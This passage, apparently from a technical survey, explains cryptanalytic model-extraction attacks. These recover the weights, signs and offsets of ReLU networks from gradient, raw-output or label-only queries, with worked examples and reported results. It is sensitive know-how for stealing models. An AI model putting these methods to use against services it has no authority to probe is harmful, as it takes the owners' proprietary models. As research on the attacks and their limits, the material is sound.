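Milli and colleagues developed the method for services that explain their predictions. A common explanation is the gradient, which shows which inputs affected the prediction most. For a linear model, a single gradient contains all the weights. For a hidden layer, their algorithm repeatedly halves a line segment until it finds two nearby points with different gradients, then subtracts one gradient from the other. They proved that, up to a constant factor, h log h queries are enough if the weight vectors are linearly independent. This number doesn't depend on the number of inputs, d, because each gradient contains one number per input. They also proved that an attacker without access to gradients could estimate each one from ordinary outputs, which multiplies the number of queries by about d.

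In their experiments, they instead trained a copy to match the gradients. For a convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries.

Jagielski and colleagues built the first practical attack that used only the outputs. They trained networks with one hidden layer on images of handwritten digits, then used the attack to copy the networks. The copies predicted the same digit as the originals on all 10,000 test images for networks of up to 50,000 parameters, and on 99.98% for networks of 100,000 parameters.

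Some large errors did not show up in these figures. About one gradient estimate in 10,000 failed and produced a wrong weight. A network with 784 inputs and 128 hidden neurons has 100,352 weights in its first layer, so about ten would be wrong at this rate. The attacker also calculates each neuron's offset from its weights, so one wrong weight makes the offset wrong too, which affects the scores for every input that activates the neuron. The predicted digit often stays the same even when the scores change.

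Carlini and colleagues compared their own attack with this earlier one on networks with a single output. They listed the larger network, 784-128-1, as having 100,480 parameters:

| Network | Attack | Queries | Bound on output error | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 0.3 million | 23 | 0.3 |
| 784-32-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 0.6 million | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
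| 784-128-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 1.2 million | 34 | 0.3 |
| 784-128-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

On the larger network, the new attack used 2^21.5 queries, about 30 per parameter, and took less than an hour. Its output error was at most 2^−24.7, nearly a billion times smaller than the earlier method's bound of 2^5.1. Carlini and colleagues calculated these upper bounds by comparing the recovered weights with the true ones, because finding the exact worst-case error is computationally infeasible in general. They also compared the outputs of the recovered and original networks on a billion random inputs. The largest difference was 10⁻⁸ for the new attack and 28 for the old one, so the earlier method's large bound reflected real errors.

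Much of the precision comes from a refinement step. The attacker uses the rough copy to predict many critical points of one neuron, and searches near each prediction for the true one. At each true critical point, w·x + b is zero, so these points determine the neuron's weights and offset much more precisely than the slopes do. This typically reduced the relative error from 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or less.

Some of these searches land on the boundary of a different neuron and contribute a false equation, even when the service answers every query correctly. A few false equations can ruin a least-squares fit, so Carlini and colleagues used a more robust regression method. If the result was still poor, they kept the original estimate. They also posed the general open problem of recovering w precisely when only somewhat more than half of the equations are approximately correct.

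### One neuron at a time, and small differences

The derivation assumes that only one neuron switches between the points the attacker compares. This can fail near (−2/9, 5/9), where the boundaries of A and B cross. If the attacker compares a point where both neurons are inactive with one where both are active, the gradient changes by (11, −10), which is the sum of the two neurons' jumps and is parallel to neither.

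Smaller steps usually prevent this. By Wu and colleagues' exact condition for the first layer, a step of size ε in both directions along δ makes another neuron switch only if that neuron's |w·x + b| is less than ε·|w·δ|. At A's critical point (−0.5, 0), B's w·x + b is −2.5, and a step along both inputs changes it by 5ε, so the result is correct for any ε below 0.5.

They also counted how often the problem occurs in six trained networks with 784 inputs and between 8 and 64 neurons in the first layer. These networks had deliberately similar neurons, which should make simultaneous switching more likely. With steps of 10^−4.5 (about 0.00003) or less, they found no cases in more than 1.5 million measurements. With steps of 10^−3, the problem occurred in all six networks, and in 3.4% of the measurements on the widest one.

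If two neurons have the same boundary, they always switch together, so the method recovers only their combined jump, whatever the step size. Other algorithms can handle such networks. In *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer ReLU Networks From Queries*, Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) proved that an algorithm can approximate any network with one hidden layer using a polynomial number of queries.

Small steps also require precise answers. Near 1, 64-bit numbers are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, and dividing by the step magnifies the rounding error to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the slope for a step of 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for a step of 10⁻¹². If the service rounds its answers, the errors are much larger. With a step of 10⁻⁶, the answers used to find A's two weights are 1.000012 and 1.000006. Rounded to five decimals, both become 1.00001, so the weights appear equal in size although one is twice the other. A step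 of 0.1 gives 2.2 and 1.6, which this rounding leaves unchanged, but in a network with many neurons such a large step would often cross other boundaries.

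## Recovering deeper layers and the signs of their neurons

The attack on a deep network starts at the first hidden layer and works forward. Once the attacker has a layer's weights, offsets and signs, they can compute its outputs for any query, which are the inputs to the next layer. The attacker then has to recover a network with one fewer hidden layer. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, call this peeling off a layer. Carlini and colleagues worked this way in 2020, and later attacks follow the same order.

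Deeper layers are harder to recover because the attacker controls their inputs only through the layers before them. For example, suppose neurons A and B from the previous section feed another hidden neuron, C. If A and B output a and b, C outputs max(0, 3a − b − 3).

### Partial signatures

At the query (1, 1), a is 2 and b is 3, so 3a − b − 3 is zero and this is a critical point of C. Both A and B are active there. The gradient of C's weighted sum is therefore 3·(2, −1) − (1, 4) = (5, −7), and the attacker measures a jump in slope proportional to it. The attacker already knows A's and B's weight vectors, so it remains to solve

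s·(2, −1) + t·(1, 4) = (5, −7),

which gives s = 3 and t = −1. These are C's weights, up to the usual common factor, and the offset of −3 follows from the critical point. The unknown scales of A and B don't matter, because C's weights absorb them.

The query (0, 0) is also a critical point of C, with a = 1 and b = 0. But B is inactive there, so small steps don't change b. The jump is therefore proportional to 3·(2, −1), and the attacker learns nothing about C's weight for B. In a wide network, roughly half of the previous layer may be inactive at any one critical point, and the signature recovered there lacks the weights for those neurons.

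The attacker fills the gaps by combining critical points. Suppose a neuron has the weights (2, −4, 1, 6, −3). One critical point, where the third and fifth neurons upstream are inactive, might give (1, −2, ?, 3, ?). Another, where the fourth is inactive, might give (−4, 8, −2, ?, 6). In both, the second weight is −2 times the first, so the two partial signatures probably belong to the same neuron. Dividing the second signature by −4 and combining it with the first gives (1, −2, 0.5, 3, −1.5), which is half the true weight vector. The signatures must overlap in at least two weights for this test to work, because rescaling can make any single pair of nonzero numbers match.

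Random searches often leave some of a neuron's weights unknown. To find them, the attacker follows the neuron's boundary to places where other upstream neurons are active. For example, C's boundary runs along the line x₂ = 2x₁ while B is inactive, then bends at (2/9, 4/9), where it crosses B's boundary. Beyond the bend, B is active, so every critical point on C's boundary reveals both of C's weights.

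### Signs by exhaustive search or by equations

The shortcut of guessing the signs and adding a linear function to the output doesn't work in a deeper network. The linear function would have to be added inside the neurons of the next layer, which have no direct connection to the earlier inputs. A wrong sign therefore usually makes the next layer's signatures wrong too.

The exhaustive search that Carlini and colleagues used would have to try about 10⁷⁷ combinations of signs for a layer of 256 neurons. Moving each neuron's w·x + b separately avoids the search, but requires as many independent directions of movement as the layer has neurons.

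By making small changes to a query, an attacker can move a deeper layer's outputs in fewer independent directions than the first layer's, because ReLUs block some of the changes. Canales-Martínez and colleagues counted these directions in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. Averaged over 10,000 random inputs, there were 127 for the first layer, 80 for the second, and 68 for the fourth and later layers. The number levels off because each layer mixes its inputs before its ReLUs block some of the results, and it can't rise again, however wide the later layers are.

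Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced exhaustive search with three methods whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. The simplest solves one system of equations to find the signs of all the neurons in a layer. Near a chosen query, the change in the output is the sum, over the layer's neurons, of the change in each neuron's w·x + b times an unknown coefficient. The coefficient is zero for an inactive neuron.

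The network 6·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − max(0, x₁ + 4x₂ − 2) + 1 from the previous section shows how this works. The attacker knows A's signature as x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5 and B's as x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, but not their signs. Starting from (1, 0), a step of 0.1 along x₁ changes both expressions by 0.1 and raises the network's output by 1.2. A step of 0.1 along x₂ changes them by −0.05 and 0.4 and lowers the output by 0.6. The coefficients must therefore satisfy

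0.1c_A + 0.1c_B = 1.2 and −0.05c_A + 0.4c_B = −0.6.

The solution is c_A = 12 and c_B = 0, so A is active at (1, 0) and B is not. A's expression is positive there and B's is negative, so both signatures already have the right sign.

For n neurons, this takes n + 1 queries, but it needs n independent equations and therefore n directions of movement. In a network whose layers don't get wider, the attacker can usually get these directions for the first two hidden layers by finding a query at which the whole first layer is active. For later layers, the method works only if each layer is about half as wide as the one before.

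### Signs by comparing two sides of a boundary

The second method, called the neuron wiggle, still works when there are too few directions to solve the equations. From a critical point of one neuron, the attacker takes a small step that changes this neuron's w·x + b as much as possible, and then takes the opposite step from the same point. The best step changes the layer's inputs in proportion to the neuron's weights, or as nearly as the available directions allow. The attacker can calculate this step without knowing the sign, because negating the weights only swaps the two steps.

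The neuron contributes to the change in the output only on its active side, because its ReLU outputs zero on the inactive side. The attacker therefore guesses that the neuron is active on the side where the output changes more.

This guess can be wrong because other neurons in the layer also change the output. Suppose they change it by 3 on the active side and by −3 on the inactive side. If the target neuron adds 4 on the active side, the totals are 7 and −3, and the guess is right. If it adds −4, the totals are −1 and −3, and the guess is wrong. When the target neuron and the others push the output in opposite directions on the active side, the guess is right only if the target neuron's contribution is more than twice the size of the others' combined.

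The attacker repeats the test at many critical points and takes the majority result. A different set of later neurons is active at each point, so the contributions reach the output with different coefficients. Canales-Martínez and colleagues used 200 critical points per neuron. They call the share of points that agree with the majority the confidence level, which ranges from 0.5 (an even split) to 1 (unanimous).

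In the last hidden layer, the coefficients are the same at every critical point, because only the linear output layer follows. A neuron with a small outgoing weight can therefore give the same wrong result every time. The third method uses these fixed coefficients. The attacker measures each one from a change of slope and then, much as in Milli and colleagues' method, solves linear equations over random queries to find which of two possible orientations each neuron has. The whole layer takes 4n + 1 queries for a network with one output.

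### The test on a CIFAR-10 network

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested the methods on a network with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, ten outputs and about 1.25 million parameters. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 52% of the test images correctly, which is typical for a fully connected network.

The equations gave every sign in the first two layers, with 257 queries and about 16 seconds per layer. The method for the last hidden layer also got all 256 signs right. The researchers used the wiggle for the five layers in between, where its first pass got three of 1,280 signs wrong. In a separate run over all eight layers, it got ten of 2,048 signs wrong, all with low confidence. For one neuron, the tests split 105 to 95 in favour of the wrong sign. The researchers expected that testing more critical points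 would correct such cases, and estimated that a 256-core computer could find all the signs in about half an hour.

They assumed that the attacker already had the correct signature of every neuron, so they tested sign recovery rather than a complete attack. They found the signs for a network with 1.25 million parameters, but nobody had recovered that network's signatures from queries.

### Signatures as the bottleneck

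Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, studied both steps and found that recovering the signatures was the bottleneck. They extracted a network of 16,721 parameters, trained on images of handwritten digits, in 98 minutes. But on a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, their attack did not get past the third layer, and after 36 hours it had recovered six of the 16 neurons in the fourth. A separate attempt on the eighth layer recovered none of its neurons, even though the attack had the true weights of all the earlier layers.

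Foerster and colleagues also found that, for many neurons in smaller networks, the wiggle's confidence level stayed low however many critical points they added. They went back to exhaustive search for neurons with a confidence below 0.75, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of such neurons.

In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) identified two main problems that stalled signature recovery and built an attack that gets further.

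The first is rank deficiency, where the attacker has fewer independent measurements than unknown weights. If two neurons are active in the first layer and three in the second, the attacker can move the second layer's outputs in only two independent directions, too few to determine three weights of a third-layer neuron. With more layers before the target layer, it is more likely that one of them has too few active neurons. In the fourth layer of a network with eight neurons per layer, the original method had a unique solution at only about 6% of the critical points.

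A deficient critical point still narrows the possibilities, and Liu and colleagues combine pairs of them. Suppose a neuron has the weights (3, −1, 2, 1). At one critical point, the attacker can change the first two inputs only by equal amounts, so it learns only the sum of their weights, and the possible signatures are (2 − t, t, 2, 1) for any t. At a second critical point, the attacker can change the second and third inputs only by equal amounts, and the unknown scale is twice as large, so the possible signatures are (6, s, 2 − s, 2) for any s. If both points belong to the same neuron, some multiple of the first list must equal the second. The last weight shows that the multiple is 2. The first weight then gives t = −1, and the second gives s = −2. As a check, the third weights also match, since 2·2 = 2 − (−2).

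The check matters because the attacker doesn't know in advance which critical points belong together. If there were as many unknowns as equations, even two unrelated points would have a solution, so Liu and colleagues require more equations than unknowns. In the same small network, these intersections let them use at least 90% of the target layer's critical points.

The second problem is that neurons from deeper layers can look as if they belong to the layer under attack. Carlini and colleagues assumed that signatures from deeper neurons would almost never agree, so they accepted any signature that appeared at more than two critical points. But at (0, 0), (−1, −2) and (−2, −4), only A is active upstream of C, so C's jump is proportional to (2, −1) at all three points. An attacker working on the first layer would record a neuron with the weights (1, −0.5) and an offset of zero, but no such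 neuron exists.

To catch these cases, Liu and colleagues check whether the supposed boundary continues where it should. The false neuron's boundary would pass through (1, 2), but the network's slope doesn't change there because C's real boundary has bent away, which a first-layer boundary cannot do. In later layers, the attacker looks for bends that the recovered layers don't explain, checking about 100 places per critical point. Some critical points from deeper layers still pass this test, so the attack also discards candidates that have few supporting critical points, have many gaps, or match points already traced to deeper layers.

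Wide layers have less of this noise, because two critical points are less likely to share the same pattern of active neurons. In the fourth layer of a network with sixteen hidden layers of 256 neurons, 100,000 critical points produced 189 candidates with more than two points each, and only three were false.

### The first complete attack on eight hidden layers

To recover the signs, Liu and colleagues combined the equations with the wiggle. If a layer has eight neurons and the attacker can move them in five independent directions, there are five equations for eight unknown coefficients. An inactive neuron's coefficient is zero, so if the wiggle has identified three inactive neurons with high confidence, the attacker can drop those coefficients and solve for the other five. The attacker can also add equations from nearby queries where the same neurons are active in the target layer and all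 later layers.

In the second to eighth layers of a network with eight neurons per layer, the wiggle alone found 44 of 56 signs and the combination found all 56. On the CIFAR-10 network of Canales-Martínez and colleagues, the wiggle alone, limited to a million critical points, made 15 mistakes and the combination made none. In both comparisons, the methods were given the true weights of the earlier layers. *Normal Alignment* (2026) extends the equations to services that return only labels.

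Liu and colleagues then ran the whole attack, using only queries and raw outputs, on three trained networks:

| Network | Hidden layers recovered | Effective weights recovered in each of those layers | Coverage | Time | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 inputs, eight layers of 8, ten outputs | 8 | 90–100% | 73% | 19.5 hours | 930 million |
| 784 inputs, eight layers of 8, one output | 8 | 85–100% | 75% | 1.8 hours | 300 million |
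| 784 inputs, eight layers of 16, one output | 6 | 90–100% | – | stopped in layer 7 | – |

A weight is effective if some input in the search region activates both of the neurons it connects. Coverage is the share of random inputs in the region for which no missing weight matters. The region was a large box reaching 1,000 in each direction from the origin, so these percentages don't describe the copies' accuracy on photographs or digits. In the first network, 60 of the 64 hidden neurons switched between active and inactive somewhere in the box, and in the second, 57 of 64 did. The others were always active or always inactive, and the attacker doesn't need to recover them individually.

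Across all layers, the attack recovered 99.9% of the first network's effective weights and 99.7% of the second's. These totals make the attack look more successful than it was, because about 98% of the first network's weights are in its first layer, which is the easiest to recover. Coverage is lower because one missing weight can affect many inputs, and one in the first network's fourth layer affected 23% of them. On about three quarters of the inputs, the copies' outputs had a relative error of at most 0.04% for the first network and 0.003% for the second.

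More queries would recover some of the missing weights but not all. If every critical point of a neuron lies where a certain upstream neuron is inactive, the attacker cannot recover the weight between them, even if both neurons are active together elsewhere. Liu and colleagues call such weights unreachable. When they doubled the number of critical points on the second network, it still had eight unreachable weights.

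### Errors that grow from layer to layer

Small errors accumulated in the attack on the third network in the table. When Liu and colleagues supplied the true weights of all the earlier layers, the attack recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in each layer from the fourth to the eighth. When it relied on its own results, it found only 12 of the 16 signatures in the seventh layer, with low precision. It couldn't determine the signs and so couldn't continue.

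An error in one layer can grow in the next when upstream neurons have similar effects. Suppose two upstream neurons have the weights (2, −1) and (2, −1.1), and the next neuron gives them the weights 3 and −1. The attacker measures a jump of (4, −1.9). With the correct upstream weights, solving the equations gives 3 and −1 exactly. But if the attacker has recorded −1.11 instead of −1.1, an error of about 1%, the solution is 2.91 and −0.91, so the second weight is off by 9%.

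Each neuron is recovered only up to an unknown scale factor, and differences between these factors make the equations more sensitive. In one layer, Liu and colleagues found that the largest factor was 289 times the smallest. Rescaling the equations before solving them made the partial weights in the next layer about ten times more precise. The attack also refines each finished layer with many critical points, as Carlini and colleagues did. Foerster and colleagues had advised leaving this step out because it took 33 times as long as recovering the signatures. Liu and colleagues made it fast by reusing critical points they had already collected. They still name limited numerical precision as the main obstacle to recovering deeper layers.

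Abad and colleagues reduce these errors by combining the jumps in all the outputs. If the jumps are not multiples of one vector, more than one neuron has switched and the attacker can discard the measurement. Using several outputs also makes the wiggle more reliable, because a neuron with an unfavourable coefficient for one output may have a better one for another.

In a deep network, the ratios between the outputs' jumps give the outgoing weights of neurons in the last hidden layer, up to a common factor for each neuron. An attacker could collect these ratios before recovering any of the earlier layers, so it might be possible to work from both ends of the network. But the ratios alone don't determine the offsets or, in general, the signs, and the attacker can't be sure which layer a jump came from. Abad and colleagues leave the two-ended attack as an open problem. They tested their estimator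 only on networks with one hidden layer, where it needed 1,570 queries for each critical point, compared with about 6,270 for the 2020 method.

### Wide layers after narrow ones

A layer that is much wider than an earlier one causes problems at several steps. Suppose a layer of 256 neurons follows a layer of eight. Even if all eight are active, the attacker can move the 256 neurons in only eight independent directions, so there are only eight equations for the signs, with 256 unknowns. The wiggle also gets weaker. Canales-Martínez and colleagues roughly estimate that having d directions instead of n multiplies the target neuron's signal by √(d/n), which is 0.18 here, while the noise from the other neurons stays the same.

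The signatures of the following layer are even harder to recover. If 128 of the 256 neurons are active at a critical point, the attacker has eight measurements for 128 weights, which leaves 120 unknowns. Combining two such points would require more than 241 weights in common, but typically only about 64 neurons would be active at both.

At least the signs can still be recovered when the hidden layers are moderately wider than the input. Canales-Martínez and colleagues recovered every sign in a network with 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 200 neurons each. They chose its weights at random and set the offsets so that each neuron was active half the time. These conditions are more favourable than those in most trained networks.

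An experiment by Biswas and colleagues suggests that inactive neurons cause much of the difficulty. They compared ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero, so neurons with negative values still affect later layers. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic network, they recovered 51 to 57 neurons per run with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. Their software had access to the network's internal values, so the result is evidence about the geometry, not a working attack.

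The largest fully connected network with raw outputs that an attack has recovered from start to finish is still the 784-128-1 network of 2020, which has one hidden layer and 100,480 parameters. The deepest are Liu and colleagues' two networks, each with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. The larger has about 25,000 parameters.

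## Recovering weights when only the predicted label is returned

Attacks that use raw outputs find a neuron's boundary by looking for a jump in the output's slope. When a service returns only the predicted class, there is no slope to measure, because the answer changes only at the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest logit. An attacker can still recover weights because the decision boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces that meet where a neuron switches on or off.

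### Where the decision boundary bends

Suppose we see only whether the output of the network from the earlier sections, 6·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − max(0, x₁ + 4x₂ − 2) + 1, is positive. Where neuron A is inactive and B is active, the output is 3 − x₁ − 4x₂, so the decision boundary is the line x₁ + 4x₂ = 3. Where both are active, the decision boundary is the line 11x₁ − 10x₂ + 9 = 0. The decision boundary bends where these two lines meet, at (−1/9, 7/9), which lies on A's boundary.

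At the bend, the gradient changes from (−1, −4) to (11, −10). These two gradients are the normals of the two pieces, meaning each is perpendicular to its piece. They differ by (12, −6), which is six times A's weight vector. With more than two classes, the same calculation applies to the difference between the two tied logits. Biswas and colleagues show that the gradient of this difference changes by (uₘ − uₙ)·w, where w is the neuron's weight vector and uₘ and uₙ are how strongly its output feeds into each of the two logits. If uₘ and uₙ are equal, the boundary doesn't bend.

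Labels reveal the direction of each normal but not its length, so the attacker can't simply subtract one from the other. They know only that the weight vector is some combination of the two. In the example, this leaves A's direction undetermined. The network

max(0, 23x₁ − 16x₂ + 15) − max(0, x₁ + 4x₂ − 2) + 1

has the same decision boundary and returns the same label for every input, but its first weight vector points along (23, −16) instead of (2, −1).

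With more inputs, a second bend of the same neuron usually determines the direction of its weights. For example, if a neuron has weights (2, −1, 2), the normals at one bend might point along (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so every combination of them has equal first and third coordinates. At another bend they might point along (1, 0, 0) and (3, −1, 2), so the third coordinate of every combination is −2 times the second. Only multiples of (2, −1, 2) meet both conditions.

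Some neurons don't bend the decision boundary. In the example network, the output is at least 1 everywhere on B's boundary, so the decision boundary never meets it. B is active along the whole decision boundary and affects its direction, but the attacker never sees B switch.

### Finding and using the bends

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) describe the search in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* The attacker bisects between two inputs with different labels to find a point on the decision boundary, then finds a second boundary point nearby. The attacker then follows the straight line through both points until it leaves the boundary, which shows that the boundary has bent.

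The attacker measures a normal to the boundary by stepping slightly off the boundary and finding the distance back to it along each input coordinate, much as for a single neuron when the attacker can see only whether it is active. Each distance requires a separate bisection, so measuring one normal takes tens of thousands of queries for a network with 784 inputs.

As with raw outputs, the attacker recovers the layers in order, using those already recovered to calculate how each bend appears in the inputs of the next layer.

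### From four neurons to 832

In 2024 Chen and colleagues published the first label-only attack aimed at functional equivalence, which handled only two-class classifiers. They estimated that for d inputs, n hidden neurons, k hidden layers and precision ε, the attack needs about d·2ⁿ·log₂(1/ε) queries and n·2^(n²+n+k) steps of computation. That is about 17 million steps for four neurons in two layers and about 5 × 10³⁴ for ten neurons. The networks they attacked had up to 100,000 parameters but no more than four hidden neurons, so nearly all the parameters were weights on the inputs.

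Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues write in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* that this earlier attack needs polynomially many queries, but only for certain architectures. The general estimate by Chen and colleagues contains the factor 2ⁿ, so it grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Carlini and colleagues claimed that their attack needs only polynomially many queries and polynomial time. They introduced the method of following the decision boundary to its bends, and replaced the exhaustive search for signs with a vote. From a bend, the attacker walks along the decision boundary in both directions and measures the distance to where a neuron in a later layer switches. By the same reasoning as in the neuron wiggle, this distance should be shorter on the target neuron's active side, so each bend gives one vote on the neuron's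 sign. The method uses about 100 bends per neuron in the first layer and about 1,000 in later layers.

They tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 neurons, one of 64, and ten outputs. It has 832 hidden neurons, and they reported extracting all 935,370 parameters. But the test used more than labels. The software calculated the normals from the network's own weights and read its internal states to see which neurons had switched. The test also left out the time needed to group the bends by neuron. With a million bends, comparing every pair would have taken weeks.

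The researchers later added a demonstration that used only labels, on a network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) points out that this network was never trained. Its weight vectors are at right angles to each other and its offsets make each neuron active about half the time, which makes the signs much easier to find. A walk on a neuron's inactive side leaves the later layers unchanged until an earlier neuron switches, so if a neuron in a later layer switches first, the walk is on the active side.

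### Grouping the bends faster

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, made the grouping step much faster. To compare two bends in a layer with d inputs, the earlier attack computed the rank (the number of independent directions) of about 2d vectors. One of the new methods uses only four vectors, the two normals at each bend. These usually span four dimensions, but they span only three if both bends belong to the same neuron, because each pair can be combined to give that neuron's weight vector.

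The other method computes an approximate weight vector once for each bend, then checks whether two of these vectors are nearly parallel. On 2,000 bends, it cut the grouping time from about 847 hours to about one minute.

Chen, Tang and colleagues then attacked a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on images of handwritten digits. They used only labels to recover the signatures of the first two layers and of 26 neurons in the third. The second layer took 4.2 hours and about 1.8 billion queries. They estimated that the earlier method would have needed nearly 1,500 hours.

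They again read gradients from inside the network to find the bends for the 3,072-input architecture that Carlini and colleagues had used. From 100,000 bends, they recovered the first layer's signatures and 238 of the 256 in the second layer. A later section covers their attacks on convolutional networks.

### Neurons that almost never switch

Faster grouping doesn't help with a neuron that produces no bends. Carlini and colleagues' claim that their attack is polynomial assumes that the attacker can find bends for every neuron with polynomially many queries. Ito and colleagues objected in 2025 that this assumption fails in deep networks, because some neurons are active for almost every input and others for almost none.

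They trained fully connected networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons on digits and on pictures of clothing, then measured how often each neuron was active on random Gaussian inputs. In each layer they took the neuron that was inactive least often and the one that was active least often. Both frequencies fell roughly exponentially with depth. They then collected a million bends. Each neuron's share of them was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of inputs on which the neuron is active. This expression is the chance that two random inputs lie on opposite sides of the neuron's boundary. For a neuron that is inactive on one input in a million, that chance is about two in a million.

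An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, since it contributes nothing. But an always-on neuron affects every later layer, so an attacker who leaves it out will miscalculate the next layer's input and recover the wrong signatures there.

Ito and colleagues measured this error by leaving out one always-on neuron in the ninth layer and recovering neurons in the tenth. Using more bends reduced the error at first, but it then levelled off above zero. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't change the width of the target network.

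These results are strong evidence against a general claim of polynomial complexity, but they are measurements on particular trained networks, not a proof that deep networks must behave this way. The networks were also much deeper, at 20 layers, than any that an attack had recovered from raw outputs or labels.

### Recovering always-on neurons from the next layer

Ito and colleagues also proposed a remedy, cross-layer extraction. While a neuron stays active, its ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so the neuron outputs a weighted sum that the next layer includes in its own sums. The attacker can look for this contribution in the bends of the next layer.

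For example, suppose a layer has inputs z₁ and z₂, an ordinary neuron with output a, and an always-on neuron with output 2z₁ + z₂ + 50. A neuron in the next layer computes

3a − (2z₁ + z₂ + 50) + 40 = 3a − 2z₁ − z₂ − 10.

The attacker has already recovered the ordinary neuron, so they can calculate a, z₁ and z₂ at each bend. With enough bends, they can solve for the coefficients (3, −2, −1) and the constant −10, up to a common factor. This gives the always-on neuron's weight direction, (2, 1), up to sign. They can't recover its offset of 50, because the bends depend only on how the two offsets combine.

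If a layer has several always-on neurons, the attacker learns only a weighted sum of their weight vectors from each neuron in the next layer. With enough of these sums, the attacker can work out the vectors' span, meaning all their possible weighted sums, but not the individual neurons' weights, signs or offsets. The copy can use any set of vectors with the same span, with no ReLU on those neurons.

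Ito and colleagues tested this on digit classifiers with 1, 2 and 13 always-on neurons in the fourth layer. The method found the right number of always-on neurons each time and recovered the space of combinations to within an angle of about 10⁻⁸. The copy can go wrong on an input that switches one of these neurons off, or switches on one that the attacker took to be always off. If there are m always-on and always-off neurons, and each leaves its usual state with probability at most ε, the copy is correct with probability at least 1 − mε. This guarantee assumes the attacker measures the bends without error.

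### Complete attacks on trained networks

In September 2026 Ito and colleagues recovered trained deep networks using only labels. Their attack no longer needs extra queries to find the signs. The normal on the active side of a bend includes a multiple of the neuron's weight vector, so on average it is more nearly parallel to that vector than the normal on the inactive side. In the three-input example, the weight vector (2, −1, 2) is about 19 degrees from the line along the active-side normal (1, 0, 1) and about 71 degrees from the line along the inactive-side normal (0, 1, 0). The attacker combines this comparison over many bends, after correcting for other neurons with similar weights.

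On a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this method found 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers, and the boundary walk found 337. Both methods were given exact signatures, exact earlier layers and the same 50 bends per neuron.

A complete attack also has to reject false signatures. Some come from neurons in later layers, as they do with raw outputs. Others arise only with labels, when several bends lie on the same flat piece of the decision boundary, as seen from an intermediate layer, and the attacker mistakes that piece for a neuron's boundary. Ito and colleagues therefore discard a candidate if its direction matches one of the measured normals at nearly every bend. They use cross-layer extraction to fill in weights they can't recover from a neuron's own bends.

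They attacked four classifiers with 784 inputs, ten outputs and hidden layers of 16 neurons, two trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and two on Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They compared each copy with the original on 100,000 random Gaussian inputs:

| Training images | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons recovered | Queries | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
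| MNIST | 6 | 93 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 95 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

The four missing neurons were active on at most 1% of Gaussian inputs. They can't explain the lowest agreement, which came from a network with no missing neurons. Ito and colleagues name numerical error as another possible cause of disagreement. After scaling to length one, every recovered hidden weight vector was within 10⁻⁵ of the original.

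The networks have only about 14,000 parameters each, so the larger attacks used about 7.5 million queries per parameter. Collecting bends took nearly all of these queries, roughly 265,000 per bend. The researchers found no always-on neurons in these networks, so the attack did not test their remedy for such neurons. Agreement on Gaussian inputs also does not show how often the copies match the originals on real images, where a rarely active neuron might be active more often.

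### Agreement without recovery

A copy can also predict well even if the attacker has recovered few of the weights correctly. In October 2026 Biswas and colleagues combined extraction with training. They kept the weight directions that the extraction had found, estimated the offsets, searched for the correct signs, fitted a new output layer to the original network's labels and trained the remaining parameters.

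Their extraction stage relied on information that labels don't provide. It used the gaps between logits to find the decision boundary, exact gradients to measure normals, and hidden activations to group bends. It also used the true weights of earlier layers to reach deeper ones, and the true weights and offsets for the sign search. For networks with Leaky ReLU, it compared each candidate direction with the true one before accepting it. Without the logit gaps, the number of directions it accepted for one ReLU network fell from 142 of 256 to 24.

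The table shows the results for their larger networks. "Usual inputs" resemble the training data, and "other inputs" are random points from a wider range. The distilled copies learned from labels without any extracted directions.

| Network | Directions accepted | Agreement, usual inputs | Agreement, other inputs | Distilled copy, usual inputs | Distilled copy, other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
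| Synthetic data, ReLU | 139 of 256 | 100% | 43% | 100% | 33% |
| Synthetic data, Leaky ReLU | 226 of 256 | 100% | 28% | 100% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 499 of 832 | 56.40% | 34% | 50% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, Leaky ReLU | 807 of 832 | 58.29% | 34% | 53% | 22% |

The first copy matched every label on the usual inputs with only 54% of the directions recovered, while the last matched 58.29% of the labels with 97% recovered. A direction does not determine the sign or offset, and in both networks about half of the recovered signs were correct, which is no better than guessing.

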